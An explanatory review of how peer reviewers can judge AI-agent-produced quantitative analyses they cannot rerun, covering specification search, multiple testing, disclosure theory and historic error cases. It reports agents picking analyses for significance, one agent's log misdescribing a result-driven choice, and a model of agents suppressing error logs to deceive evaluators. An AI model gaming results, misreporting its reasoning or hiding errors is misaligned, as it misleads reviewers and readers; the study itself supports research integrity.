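# Evaluating AI-Generated Scientific Analyses When Reviewers Cannot Rerun the Pipeline

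## What a reviewer sees and what stays hidden

In peer review, a journal, conference or funder asks specialists to judge a piece of research before accepting it. In quantitative fields, reviewers usually receive a manuscript with tables and plots. They seldom receive the whole pipeline, meaning all the cleaning, coding choices, computation, selection and plotting that turn raw data into a reported result. In *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, Rainey (2026) looked at several replication archives in political science, where authors deposit the files behind their articles, and found that a typical project has one to six scripts and 500 to 2,500 lines of code. Rainey also quotes Buckheit and Donoho, who argued in 1995 that an article about computational science is merely "advertising" for the scholarship, which they considered to be the software and the instructions that generated the figures.

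AI systems now do much of the work in the analysis pipeline. An AI research agent is a language-model system that can take a dataset and a question, write and run analysis code over many steps, and return a finished analysis. Many of the things a reviewer can't see are also hidden when a person does the work. How much a reviewer can conclude depends on which parts of the pipeline come with the manuscript.

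### One regression, from survey to plot

In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger (1994) surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, before and after the increase. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in employment in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey, assuming that employment in the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave the original data to an agent running GPT-6-Luna and asked it for a difference-in-differences analysis and the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify.

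The agent reported that the wage rise added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true effect were zero, and researchers conventionally call values below 0.05 significant. Suppose an economist publishes the 2.97 estimate with a plot of average employment in the two states before and after the rise.

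The reviewer of such a paper would learn that the design was difference-in-differences. The paper would probably not include the wording of the request, although asking for a compelling finding differs from asking for an estimate. Some restaurants dropped out before the second survey, and an analyst can exclude or recode them. Card and Krueger's main analysis kept the 357 restaurants with employment and wage data from both rounds. Authors normally report the sample size, so the reviewer can see which choice the analyst made but not what result the other would have given.

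Then the analyst has to define employment, which can mean total headcount, full-time staff only, or full-time equivalents with or without managers. The agent used full-time equivalents without managers. It also added chain fixed effects, which let each of the four restaurant chains have its own average change. Both choices look sensible and would appear in a methods section.

A reviewer would not see how the agent arrived at its analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on 3,000 random subsamples of 150 restaurants and recomputed each final regression under the main alternatives. The employment measure and the chain effects accounted for most of the statistical significance. Agents picked a given option at least twice, and up to 12.6 times, as often when it produced the most significant result as when it did not. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, listed 26 specifications (complete sets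 of analysis choices) that it had run on the same task. It then applied a Holm correction, which adjusts p-values for the number of tests, and its p-value rose from 0.027 to 0.70.

That correction is probably too harsh. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate how strongly the choice of analysis depended on the results, and their adjusted figure for the same finding is 0.053. Two frontier models acting as reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the GPT-6-Luna analyses methodologically sound, which shows why the problem is hard to see from outside. Every choice in the paper can be defensible, and the plot for the chosen outcome and sample looks the same whether the analysis was the first attempt or the best of 26.

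### Levels of access

A reviewer's position improves with each further kind of artefact, the files that an analysis leaves behind besides the paper.

| What the reviewer has | What the reviewer can check | What remains out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Whether the printed numbers agree with each other and the stated method suits the question | Whether the code matches the text; everything the author left out |
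| Paper and code | Whether the script implements the stated method | Faults in the data; discarded runs that left no file |
| Paper, code and logs | Which other analyses came first, and when the choice fell | Faults in the data that no output exposes; reasoning outside the log |
| Paper, code, logs and data | Whether rows and columns contain what they should | Whether these files really produce the printed numbers |
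| Full rerun | Whether the same code and data give the same numbers | Whether the claim holds in new data |

A reviewer can learn only part of what an agent did from its code. In the minimum-wage experiment, 97.9% of the agents ran an analysis by typing commands straight into the terminal before they wrote any script to a file. About 23.5% edited the final analysis script after they had begun writing the report. An archive with a single script in it shows neither. The script is still worth reading, because it can run and be wrong. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots and found that agents removed almost all loud failures, where the script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, where it runs and returns a wrong value.

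A log, or trace log, is the time-ordered record of commands, code versions, outputs and intermediate decisions. A second experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues, which used survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state from 46 countries, shows its value. The agent ran the same regression on six welfare outcomes. Its log shows that it led with the one about unemployment because "it has the clearest negative estimate", which a reader could not learn from the finished analysis.

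In the same log, the agent also described the six-way comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Reruns on subsamples contradicted this, because the agent chose that analysis at 2.42 times its overall rate when the result looked as favourable as the original. The commands and outputs in a log are therefore better evidence than the explanations around them. The GPT models return only summaries of their internal reasoning, so some of the deliberation is missing from the log. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, add that such traces are usually too long for a person to review.

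Some errors are visible only in the data. Gunsilius and colleagues opened the data file that Miao, Pritchard and Zou had distributed with an earlier study of the same immigration question, and found respondents assigned to the wrong country, probably through a faulty merge. A flawless analysis script can still run on such a file. The results were similar on a corrected version, and Gunsilius and colleagues suspect that the error arose when the file was packaged for release, after the analysis behind the paper. If so, the deposited data differ from the data that produced the printed numbers, and reviewers may never be able to resolve that discrepancy by inspection alone.

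### Why a willing reviewer may be unable to rerun

Confidentiality is the most familiar obstacle. Laws or contracts often forbid sharing hospital records, tax files and company data, so the reviewer may read code that only the author can run, unless an outside body with its own access to the data reruns it.

Rerunning an analysis can also be too expensive. Training a large model again, or repeating a long simulation, can exceed any reviewer's budget. A single regression takes seconds to rerun, but finding out how an agent came to choose it can take many agent runs. Gunsilius and colleagues used 3,000 to do this for one coefficient.

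The model behind an AI agent's analysis usually sits on a provider's servers, and the provider can withdraw it. A newer model may not give the same results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou instructed agents to adopt views for or against immigration and found that the agents' estimates tended to follow the assigned view. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated this with the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got similar results. They found that 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects on welfare support, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned view. A reviewer with only the newer models would have wrongly concluded that the original result could not be reproduced.

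Even when the model is still available, the same request on the same data can lead to a different analysis, because language models draw their words at random from a predicted distribution. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration agent 20 times on the full dataset, 13 runs led with the original analysis and seven with something else. A mismatch is therefore not proof of error. Rerunning the agent's saved script is a much stricter test, since an ordinary regression should return the same coefficient every time.

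Reviewers are also short of time. Lotz and Wenzel describe journals and conferences as reaching the limits of their reviewing capacity, and few unpaid reviewers will work through 2,500 lines of someone else's code. Demand for checking is growing among authors too. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported substantial demand for verification of AI output, and published the results in *AI in Science*.

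### Reproducibility, robustness and replication

Fields use these words loosely and sometimes interchangeably, but they name different checks.

Computational reproducibility means getting the same numbers from the same data and code. The result is reproducible in this sense if rerunning the agent's saved script on the 410 restaurants returns 2.97. This check shows whether the reported number came from the stated pipeline, and it catches mistyped figures, missing files and numbers copied from the wrong run. It does not detect a bad merge or a selective choice of outcome, because the script returns the same number each time despite these problems.

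Robustness is whether a result holds under other reasonable choices on the same data. Unlike the agent's specification, Card and Krueger's includes managers, adds an indicator for company ownership and uses a conventional formula for the standard errors. It gives an increase of 2.30 employees with a p-value of 0.055. The effect has the same direction and roughly the same size, but it is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. A reader who had seen only the agent's version would have no warning of this.

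Replication tests the same claim on new data, such as another state's wage rise, to see whether the finding holds beyond the sample that suggested it. Selectively reported findings are less likely to pass this check than any other. In a simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues built datasets about a job programme that had no effect on anything and asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding. It reported a significant one on 97 of 99 datasets. They also took programs that agents had written in a companion experiment and ran them on fresh data with no effect. Significant results appeared only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time, about what a valid test should give. The code was sound, and the false findings came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data. Rerunning the same code on the same data would have reproduced every one of them.

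### What changes when an agent does the work

A large language model produces text by predicting the next word or word fragment, adding it to its input and repeating. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called the harness, lets it use tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a script, and the harness executes it and feeds the output back. The model then writes the next action. Claude Code and Codex, two products that recur in this literature, both work this way. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reserve the term autonomous research agent for systems that carry out at least one stage of research and choose their own next action within that stage. This excludes a chatbot that a person prompts step by step.

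Extra analyses now cost almost nothing. Galiani and colleagues estimate that each additional correct answer from using an agent instead of a chatbot costs between $0.02 and $1.13. In the minimum-wage experiment, GPT-6.1-Sol counted between 6 and 194 tests in its own work across subsamples, and 1,252 in one run on data where the researchers had shuffled which restaurants faced the higher wage. Human analysts also search through specifications, but a search of that size would once have taken weeks, and someone would have remembered doing it.

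A reviewer can ask a human analyst why certain restaurants are missing from the data, but there may be nobody to ask when an agent did the analysis. A language model keeps no memory between runs unless the harness stores notes, so if asked later, it produces a new explanation without remembering the analysis. The person who submitted the paper may know only the request and the final report.

The harness, however, can save every message, command and output, which is more than most human analysts could supply. Disclosing these records is feasible at scale. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) draws on a public collection of 5,850 coding sessions whose transcripts take up 10.4 gigabytes, or under two megabytes a session. Vendors have begun to advertise this possibility, and Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) promises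 "auditable artifacts". But Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, nearly all built on language models, and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. For most of these systems, then, a reviewer can inspect at most the paper and the code.

### How widely researchers use agents

The best figures on how many researchers use coding agents come from social science, and from Anthropic, which sells one of the agents. Its *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 used a coding agent more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Respondents had signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than their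 colleagues. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use in the surveyed group had doubled to 40% by October. The same study gave two months of Claude Code to 400 researchers who had not yet adopted agents. They became more likely than a control group to use AI for data cleaning (34% against 25%), analysis (42% against 35%) and robustness checks (39% against 28%), which are largely steps that a reviewer cannot see.

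Usage records from other sciences show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the share devoted to data analysis was 33.7% for Claude and 48.1% for Claude Code. In shared scientific software, however, *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) found only 58 adopters of AI coding agents among 18,247 repositories, or 0.32%. These repositories hold tools that many projects reuse, so the figure is weak evidence about the scripts behind individual papers, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from economists to all of science.

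*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts, collected in mid-2025, in which researchers described one occasion when they had used AI for programming and how they had judged the result. Just over half mentioned running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person, so a journal's reviewer may well be the first person other than the authors to look at the code. The accounts are recollections, and some respondents may have done more checking than they wrote down. How confident they felt about their checking was not reliably associated with the checks they described, but it was associated with how much they trusted the tool and how capable they felt of doing the work themselves.

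## What theory says can be learned from a report alone

A reviewer who has only the paper can still reason about what the authors may have left out. Probability theory gives the size of the error that an unreported search through many analyses can cause, and economists have studied when people disclose information they have reason to hide. Most of these arguments depend on how many analyses the authors or their AI agent ran, which papers seldom report.

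### The arithmetic of hidden search

Suppose an agent tests for an effect that does not exist and counts a result as significant when its p-value is below α, usually 0.05. A single test is then non-significant with probability 1 − α, or 95%. If the agent runs k independent tests, all of them are non-significant with probability (1 − α)^k, so at least one is significant with probability 1 − (1 − α)^k. With 20 tests, this probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An agent that runs 20 such tests and reports only the one with the lowest p-value will therefore report a false positive 64% of the time.

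Twenty regressions on the same 410 restaurants are not independent, because they share most of their data. If all 20 are nearly the same regression, the chance of at least one false positive is only about 5%. However much the tests overlap, that chance cannot exceed k times α, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by k, the number of tests. The Holm correction used in the minimum-wage experiment refines this method. Neither correction accounts for overlap, so the corrected p-value of 0.70 was probably too high.

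A reviewer who does not know k can still use the limit by calculating the largest k for which the printed p-value, multiplied by k, stays below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 fails with only two tests, since doubling it gives 0.06. A p-value of one in a million stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by the 1,252 tests that GPT-6.1-Sol counted in one run. This calculation only accounts for chance, and a bad merge or a coding error can produce a tiny p-value on the first attempt.

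Searches can be especially large in studies where AI agents are the subjects, because the researcher can also vary the prompt wording, the model version, the rules for reading the output and much else. According to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), many of these choices are not visible in the published work.

### Picking the best score

In machine learning, the reported result is often an accuracy score on a test set, and the hidden search is trying several methods and reporting the highest score. If a method answers 70% of questions correctly in the long run, its measured score on 1,000 test questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points.

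Now suppose a team tries ten equally good methods whose scores have independent errors. The average score is still 70%, but the team reports the highest of the ten. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tabulate how far the highest of several noisy scores lies above the truth on average. For ten scores with normally distributed errors, this gap is 1.54 standard errors, or 2.2 points, so the team would typically report about 72.2%. They also prove an upper limit on this average gap for independent errors of any shape, which is 2.12 standard errors here, or 3.1 points.

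Correlation between the methods' scores reduces the inflation. If every method faces the same test items, an unusually easy set raises all ten scores together, so only the part of the error that differs between methods can affect which one scores highest. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ and the errors are normally distributed, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, the 2.2-point inflation falls to 1.0 points.

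Viakhirev and colleagues measured this with eight configurations of one small language model, which differed in prompting and in how randomly the model chose its words. When all eight answered the same 64 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the best configuration's true accuracy, compared with 18.9 points when each configuration answered its own eight questions. Some of the difference comes from the smaller question sets, which make every score noisier, so the difference overstates the effect of correlation alone.

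Zhang and Zhao (2026) report in *Winning by Peeking* that their program Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good prediction model, appeared to beat two established competitors on 57.1% of 513 datasets. Orcetra had scored dozens of candidate models on the test data and reported the best, while the competitors used the test data once. The resulting bias was 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what the common approximation σ√(2 ln k) predicts, where σ is the standard error and k is the number of candidates. The approximation itself is too high (for ten candidates it gives 2.15 standard errors instead of 1.54), but most of the gap arose because the candidates were scored on the same test rows.

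When Zhang and Zhao reran datasets under a corrected protocol, Orcetra's share of wins on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Selection on the test data explained 4.8 percentage points of the drop. Most of the rest came from computing time, because Orcetra had used a median of 120 seconds per dataset when the nominal limit was 60. A reviewer could have suspected the search from the paper's description and applied the formula, but still missed the larger problem of computing time, because no results table would have shown it.

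A small bias also matters more when two systems are close. In simulations, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a system's score is inflated by 1.5 points when three versions are tried and by 4.0 points when 50 are tried. A comparison is therefore "partly measuring who searched harder" if one team tried three versions and its rival tried 50.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes that leaderboards publish scores statistically corrected for selection and the probability that each model really holds each rank. A leaderboard's operator can calculate these because they have every entry. A reviewer usually has only the winner and a few baselines, and cannot calculate a correction without the number of discarded runs and some idea of how they overlap. For agents, Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the selection by replaying the agent, which requires both the agent and the data.

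### What a significant result is worth

Readers mostly want to know how likely a significant finding is to be true, which also depends on how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true to begin with. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, works this out with Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, and Pollanen uses the term leverage, Λ, for power divided by the false-positive rate. The probability that a significant finding is true is then

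πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π).

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with 80% power and α at 0.05. They will detect 80 of the true effects and get 45 false positives from the other 900. Of the 125 significant findings, 64% are true.

If each researcher tries up to k specifications and stops at the first significant one, the false-positive rate becomes 1 − (1 − α)^k, as before. Power also rises, because true effects get more chances too, but it starts at 80% and cannot exceed 100%. With five specifications, nearly all of the 100 true effects come out significant, along with about 204 false positives, so only 33% of the significant findings are true.

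| Analyses tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average overstatement of the best score (70% accuracy, 1,000 items) | Chance that a significant finding is true (1 in 10 hypotheses true, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | none | 64% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.8 points | 52% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.7 points | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.2 points | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 2.7 points | 15% |
| 50 | 92% | 3.3 points | 11% |

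All the figures assume independent analyses, so a search through 50 overlapping specifications usually weakens the evidence less than the last row shows. As the number of analyses grows, the last column approaches 10%, the probability a reader would have assigned without seeing the study.

Reporting some of the failures slows this decline considerably. Pollanen also considers a researcher who may publish a null result instead of trying another specification. If the researcher has a 50% chance of doing this after each failed attempt, the formula gives 51% even with unlimited specifications available. Committing to one specification in advance restores the full 64%.

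The reader of a single paper does not know which row applies. Suppose half of all authors run one test and the other half search through 20. The searchers get significant results far more often, so they write most of the papers that report them. A randomly chosen paper with a significant result therefore has a 22% chance of being right. A significant result from a single test has a 64% chance, but readers have to give it the same 22% because the two kinds of paper look alike.

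Pollanen's results apply to findings that readers know only as significant or not significant. Papers normally report estimates, standard errors and exact p-values, which contain more information. The fall in the last column is therefore a good guide for results just under the threshold but too pessimistic for very strong ones.

### When silence is informative

Careful authors in this situation have a reason to show that they ran only one test. Economists have argued that such incentives can lead to full disclosure even when no rule requires it. Sanford Grossman published one version of this argument in 1981, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives another, in which a salesman has N pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold data but cannot falsify them, and the buyer knows this.

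Suppose everyone knows that an author ran a certain robustness check, and that its result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 (the finding collapses) and 1 (the finding holds completely). If all authors kept quiet, readers would assume the average result, 0.5, so every author with a result above 0.5 would do better to publish it. The remaining silent authors would then have an average of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only the worst result stays hidden, and readers correctly interpret silence as the worst result. Economists call this process unravelling.

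Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data, much like the reader of a paper with a page limit. The salesman then reports the most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. Selective reporting does limited harm under these conditions. A reader who sees the best three of 20 runs, and knows that there were 20, can infer that the other 17 were no better than the worst of those three.

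Both results require the reader to know how much evidence exists. Milgrom said explicitly that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested treating the amount of evidence as a random number that nobody can verify, but left that case to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One of his explanations is that investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

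In the robustness example, suppose that only half of all authors ran the check, so a silent author may be hiding a bad result or may never have looked. Authors with results below about 0.41 now stay silent, and readers value silence at 0.41, the average over all silent authors, including those who never ran the check. Nobody then wants to change their behaviour, so the unravelling stops. If 90% of authors ran the check, the cut-off falls to 0.24. Readers become more suspicious of silence as the evidence becomes more common, but some authors will hide bad results until readers are certain that the evidence exists.

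The number of runs is harder to establish than the existence of a single check. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, uses the example of a hedge fund that trades privately before opening to investors and later publishes its record. Investors do not know when trading began, so however long the published record is, they cannot rule out that the manager dropped a bad early period. Jiang finds that managers will still reveal some early losses, because a very short record looks worse. An appendix with three failed runs is therefore weak evidence that there were no others.

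Disclosure also takes effort, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes the standard result that such burdens lead people with less favourable information to withhold it. An author may have to remove confidential data from a log before sharing it. This gives even honest authors a reason not to share the log, and dishonest authors can use it as an excuse.

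This suggests that inviting authors to share their logs will achieve little while logs are rare. Most of the research systems Ding and colleagues examined had released no execution traces, so a missing log currently means little. If journals expected every agent to keep a log, a missing one would become a worse sign, as in the drop from 0.41 to 0.24. The log would also have to cover all sessions on the project, because an author who can explore the data in one session and submit the log of another is in the same position as Jiang's fund manager.

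### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Readers in these disclosure models know what authors want and discount their reports accordingly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who does not make this adjustment. The paper examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and developers train the system to produce more of what people preferred.

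In this model, a state is everything true of the system's surroundings at one moment, and a run is a sequence of states. The evaluator sees each state only through an observation function, which turns it into an observation such as the contents of a log file. Several different states can lead to the same observation. The evaluator has a belief about which sequence of states lies behind the observations and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. Training on these judgements pushes the system towards runs with high apparent value, even where the true value is lower.

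Lang and colleagues measure two errors. Overestimation is how far apparent value exceeds true value, and underestimation is how far it falls short. They compare the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator with the behaviour that is best.

- Deceptive inflation occurs when the system raises its apparent performance and the evaluator's average overestimation also increases.
- Overjustification occurs when the system reduces the evaluator's underestimation but its true performance gets worse, because it spends resources on making a good impression.

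They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the states fully determine the evaluator's observations, the best-looking behaviour is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour is not the best-looking. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so this difference grows. Overestimation must therefore rise or underestimation must fall.

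In two examples, an agent installs software while an evaluator reads a log. In the first, the agent can redirect error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough and assumes that a log without errors probably means the agent never attempted the installation, the agent has an incentive to hide the errors. In the second, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can turn on detailed output that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator is too suspicious and doubts that silence means success, the agent has an incentive to produce that output anyway.

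Much of this carries over to scientific review, where the state is the whole pipeline, the observation is the manuscript, and the true value is the soundness of the analysis. If two pipelines produce the same manuscript, a reviewer, however skilled, has to give both the same verdict. An agent that suppresses a warning about dropped rows resembles the one that hides installation errors, and an agent that adds a dozen unnecessary robustness tables resembles the one with the long log. Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive, since the definition refers only to what the evaluator ends up believing.

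The optimisation carries over less well to peer review. Training can run through a very large number of comparisons, whereas an author receives a few reviews a year and may care about being right. The theorem describes the end point of training and does not show that peer review drives authors all the way there. It applies more directly to AI research agents if their developers train them on ratings of finished reports, because the raters then play the role of the evaluator who reads the log.

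Reviewers are also worse off than the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model in another respect. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions, and they set aside the case where the agent tells the evaluator how things went. Authors write the manuscript themselves, so its methods section contains only what they chose to include, whereas a log file records an error unless someone suppresses it.

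Reviewers may also know more than the evaluator in the model. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true performance disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly, a case they consider unrealistic. The evaluator would then be right on average without observing anything. The reader who knew that half of all authors search through 20 specifications was in this position. That reader had the correct figure for a typical paper, 22%, but could not tell which papers were good. Experiments on detection rates test whether actual reviewers discount for hidden work or take reports at face value. The AI reviewers that approved up to 99.5% of the minimum-wage analyses were closer to the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model, who lacks this knowledge, than to Milgrom's buyer.

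Better modelling of the evaluator solves only part of the problem. In a small test with four settings of the installation examples, a learning method that accounted for what the evaluator could not see found the best behaviour in three, while standard training found it in none. The method failed in the fourth, where the feedback did not contain the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the agent cannot learn from feedback on such logs that suppression is bad, however much feedback it receives. Reviewers' verdicts on manuscripts have the same limit, and only other evidence, such as the code or the log, can remove it.

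### Checks that authors can run first

Journals short of reviewers can use software to check papers automatically. In August 2026, Refine, an AI referee that economists built for technical checks, announced partnerships with two leading economics publishers. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie (2026) models the value of such a check when authors have the same tool.

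In the model, experts review a quarter of all submissions and judge them without error. An automated screen handles the rest, passing 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Papers approved by either route get the same stamp, and readers cannot tell which route a paper took. Fourie measures the stamp's value by its premium, the difference between the probability that a stamped paper is good and the probability that an unstamped one is.

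Authors can then run the screen before submitting and pay to repair whatever it flags. A repair changes what the screen detects but not the paper's underlying quality. Authors benefit from it only if the paper goes to the screen instead of an expert, which happens with probability 1 − p, where p is the share of papers that experts review. The gain from a repair is therefore (1 − p) times the premium, after subtracting any fee for displaying the stamp. This gain is the same for all papers, so the decision to repair does not distinguish good papers from bad ones.

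If the gain exceeds the cost, every author with a flagged paper makes the repair, and if it falls short, none do. When only some make the repair, the gain must equal the cost, and the premium equals the fee plus the repair cost divided by 1 − p. With no fee and a repair cost of 0.3, the premium in this equilibrium is 0.4. The formula does not include the screen's accuracy in trials.

When repairs are easy enough, everyone makes them and every paper passes the screen. If one paper in five is good, the premium then falls from 0.523 to 0.250. The economist Luis Garicano predicted this outcome when Refine announced its partnerships, writing that "the AI referee will find nothing new". If three papers in five are good, however, the premium rises slightly, from 0.642 to 0.667, because the working screen had been rejecting good papers, which raised the quality of the unstamped group.

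AI agents make low-effort repairs more likely, since an agent can run a checker, edit the paper and run the checker again with little effort. If the checker's result depends partly on incidental wording, this process becomes another hidden search. Suppose an unsound paper has a 20% chance of passing in any given wording. If the results are independent, an agent that tries ten wordings has about an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes.

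Fourie's result depends on the assumption that repairs leave quality unchanged and take the same effort for good and bad papers. Many repairs do improve a paper, for example when the checker finds a mistyped coefficient and the author corrects it. The journal then learns less from a pass, but readers get a more accurate paper. A check also keeps its value if authors can get an unsound paper through only by fixing the flaws the check is meant to detect. Checking whether the deposited code returns the printed numbers comes close to meeting this condition, because an author who runs the check beforehand and fixes every mismatch has made the numbers reproducible.

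## Case reports of analysis errors found from outside

In a few well-documented cases, outsiders or the authors later identified the hidden step that had gone wrong in an analysis. Four of the cases below concern analyses by people and two concern AI systems. Most of the errors were discovered because someone outside the project obtained material beyond the paper.

### The Duke cancer signatures

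In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They started with cell lines (cancer cells grown in laboratories) whose response to each drug was already known. For each drug they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant lines and found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They used a model based on those genes to classify patients. The paper reported accurate predictions for several common drugs and had 212 citations by August 2009.

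Statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tried to reproduce the method because doctors there wanted to use it. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) call this work "forensic bioinformatics", which means inferring from raw data and printed results what the original authors must have done.

Baggerly and Coombes found that some of the gene lists were off by one row. For the drug cisplatin, the Duke group had printed 45 genes and a heatmap, a coloured grid of gene activity, in which sensitive and resistant cell lines separated clearly. A heatmap drawn from the printed genes showed no separation. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with the one in the next row of the data table, the pattern appeared, and Duke's own software reproduced the published heatmap exactly. The shift explained 41 of the 45 genes. The other four were the ones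 the Duke group had singled out as biologically plausible, and two of them were not on the chip that had produced the data.

The Duke files also reversed the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels for several drugs. For doxorubicin, the paper listed 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients in its test data, but the public dataset it cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. The "sensitive" cell lines included NCI/ADR-RES, whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is a brand name of doxorubicin. If the labels are reversed, doctors who follow an otherwise accurate model will give the drug to the patients it will not help.

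Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. The researchers published a correction in 2008 and posted a new list of 95 samples, but 15 of those were duplicates, and six of the duplicated samples were again labeled both sensitive and resistant.

A careful reader of the paper could have noticed the 23 and 99 by looking up the cited dataset. Baggerly and Coombes found nearly everything else in files that the Duke group had posted, which were hard to use. One file had no names for its genes or cell lines, so they compared its 8,958 rows with public measurements until every row had an exact match. When they ran the method without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

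They had published their first doubts in 2007, about a year after the original paper, and Potti and Nevins had replied that the approach was "reproducible and robust". By 2009 clinical trials were using the signatures to assign patients to treatments. One lung cancer trial used them to choose between cisplatin and pemetrexed, and the pemetrexed labels were among those reversed.

Duke suspended the trials in late 2009 but restarted them after an external review. According to *The Economist* (2011), the reviewers had seen only material that the Duke researchers supplied. The trials ended in 2010, after a trade newsletter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Journals then retracted the main papers, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had falsified data. Baggerly and Coombes had written in 2009 of "well-meaning investigators". Their reconstruction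 could show that the labels were wrong, but not whether the errors were deliberate.

### The Reinhart–Rogoff spreadsheet

The economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt* in 2010. They compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies since 1946 at different levels of government debt. They reported average growth of −0.1% in years when debt exceeded 90% of GDP, and roughly 3 to 4% at lower levels. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the result when they argued for budget cuts.

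Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's figures for a class assignment and failed. They then sent him their working spreadsheet. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reported that the formula for the average stopped five rows too early, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This lowered the calculated average growth in the high-debt group by 0.3 percentage points.

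Other choices affected Reinhart and Rogoff's result more than their well-known spreadsheet error. They left out several high-debt years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They also averaged each country's years first, then weighted every country equally. Only seven countries were left in the high-debt group, and New Zealand's figure came from a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as 19 years of British growth. Restoring the missing years changes New Zealand's average to +2.6%, which alone raises the seven-country average by about 1.5 percentage points, five times the effect of the faulty formula.

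With all the corrections, and with every year in every country weighted equally, Herndon and colleagues found average growth of 2.2% instead of −0.1%.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error within days. They denied leaving out years selectively, saying they had not yet checked the missing data when they wrote the paper. They defended weighting countries equally as a way to stop one long episode from dominating the average. They also noted that their paper had reported median growth, which was only about one percentage point lower at high debt. Even in the corrected figures, average growth was slower when debt was above 90% of GDP (2.2%) than when it was just below (3.2%).

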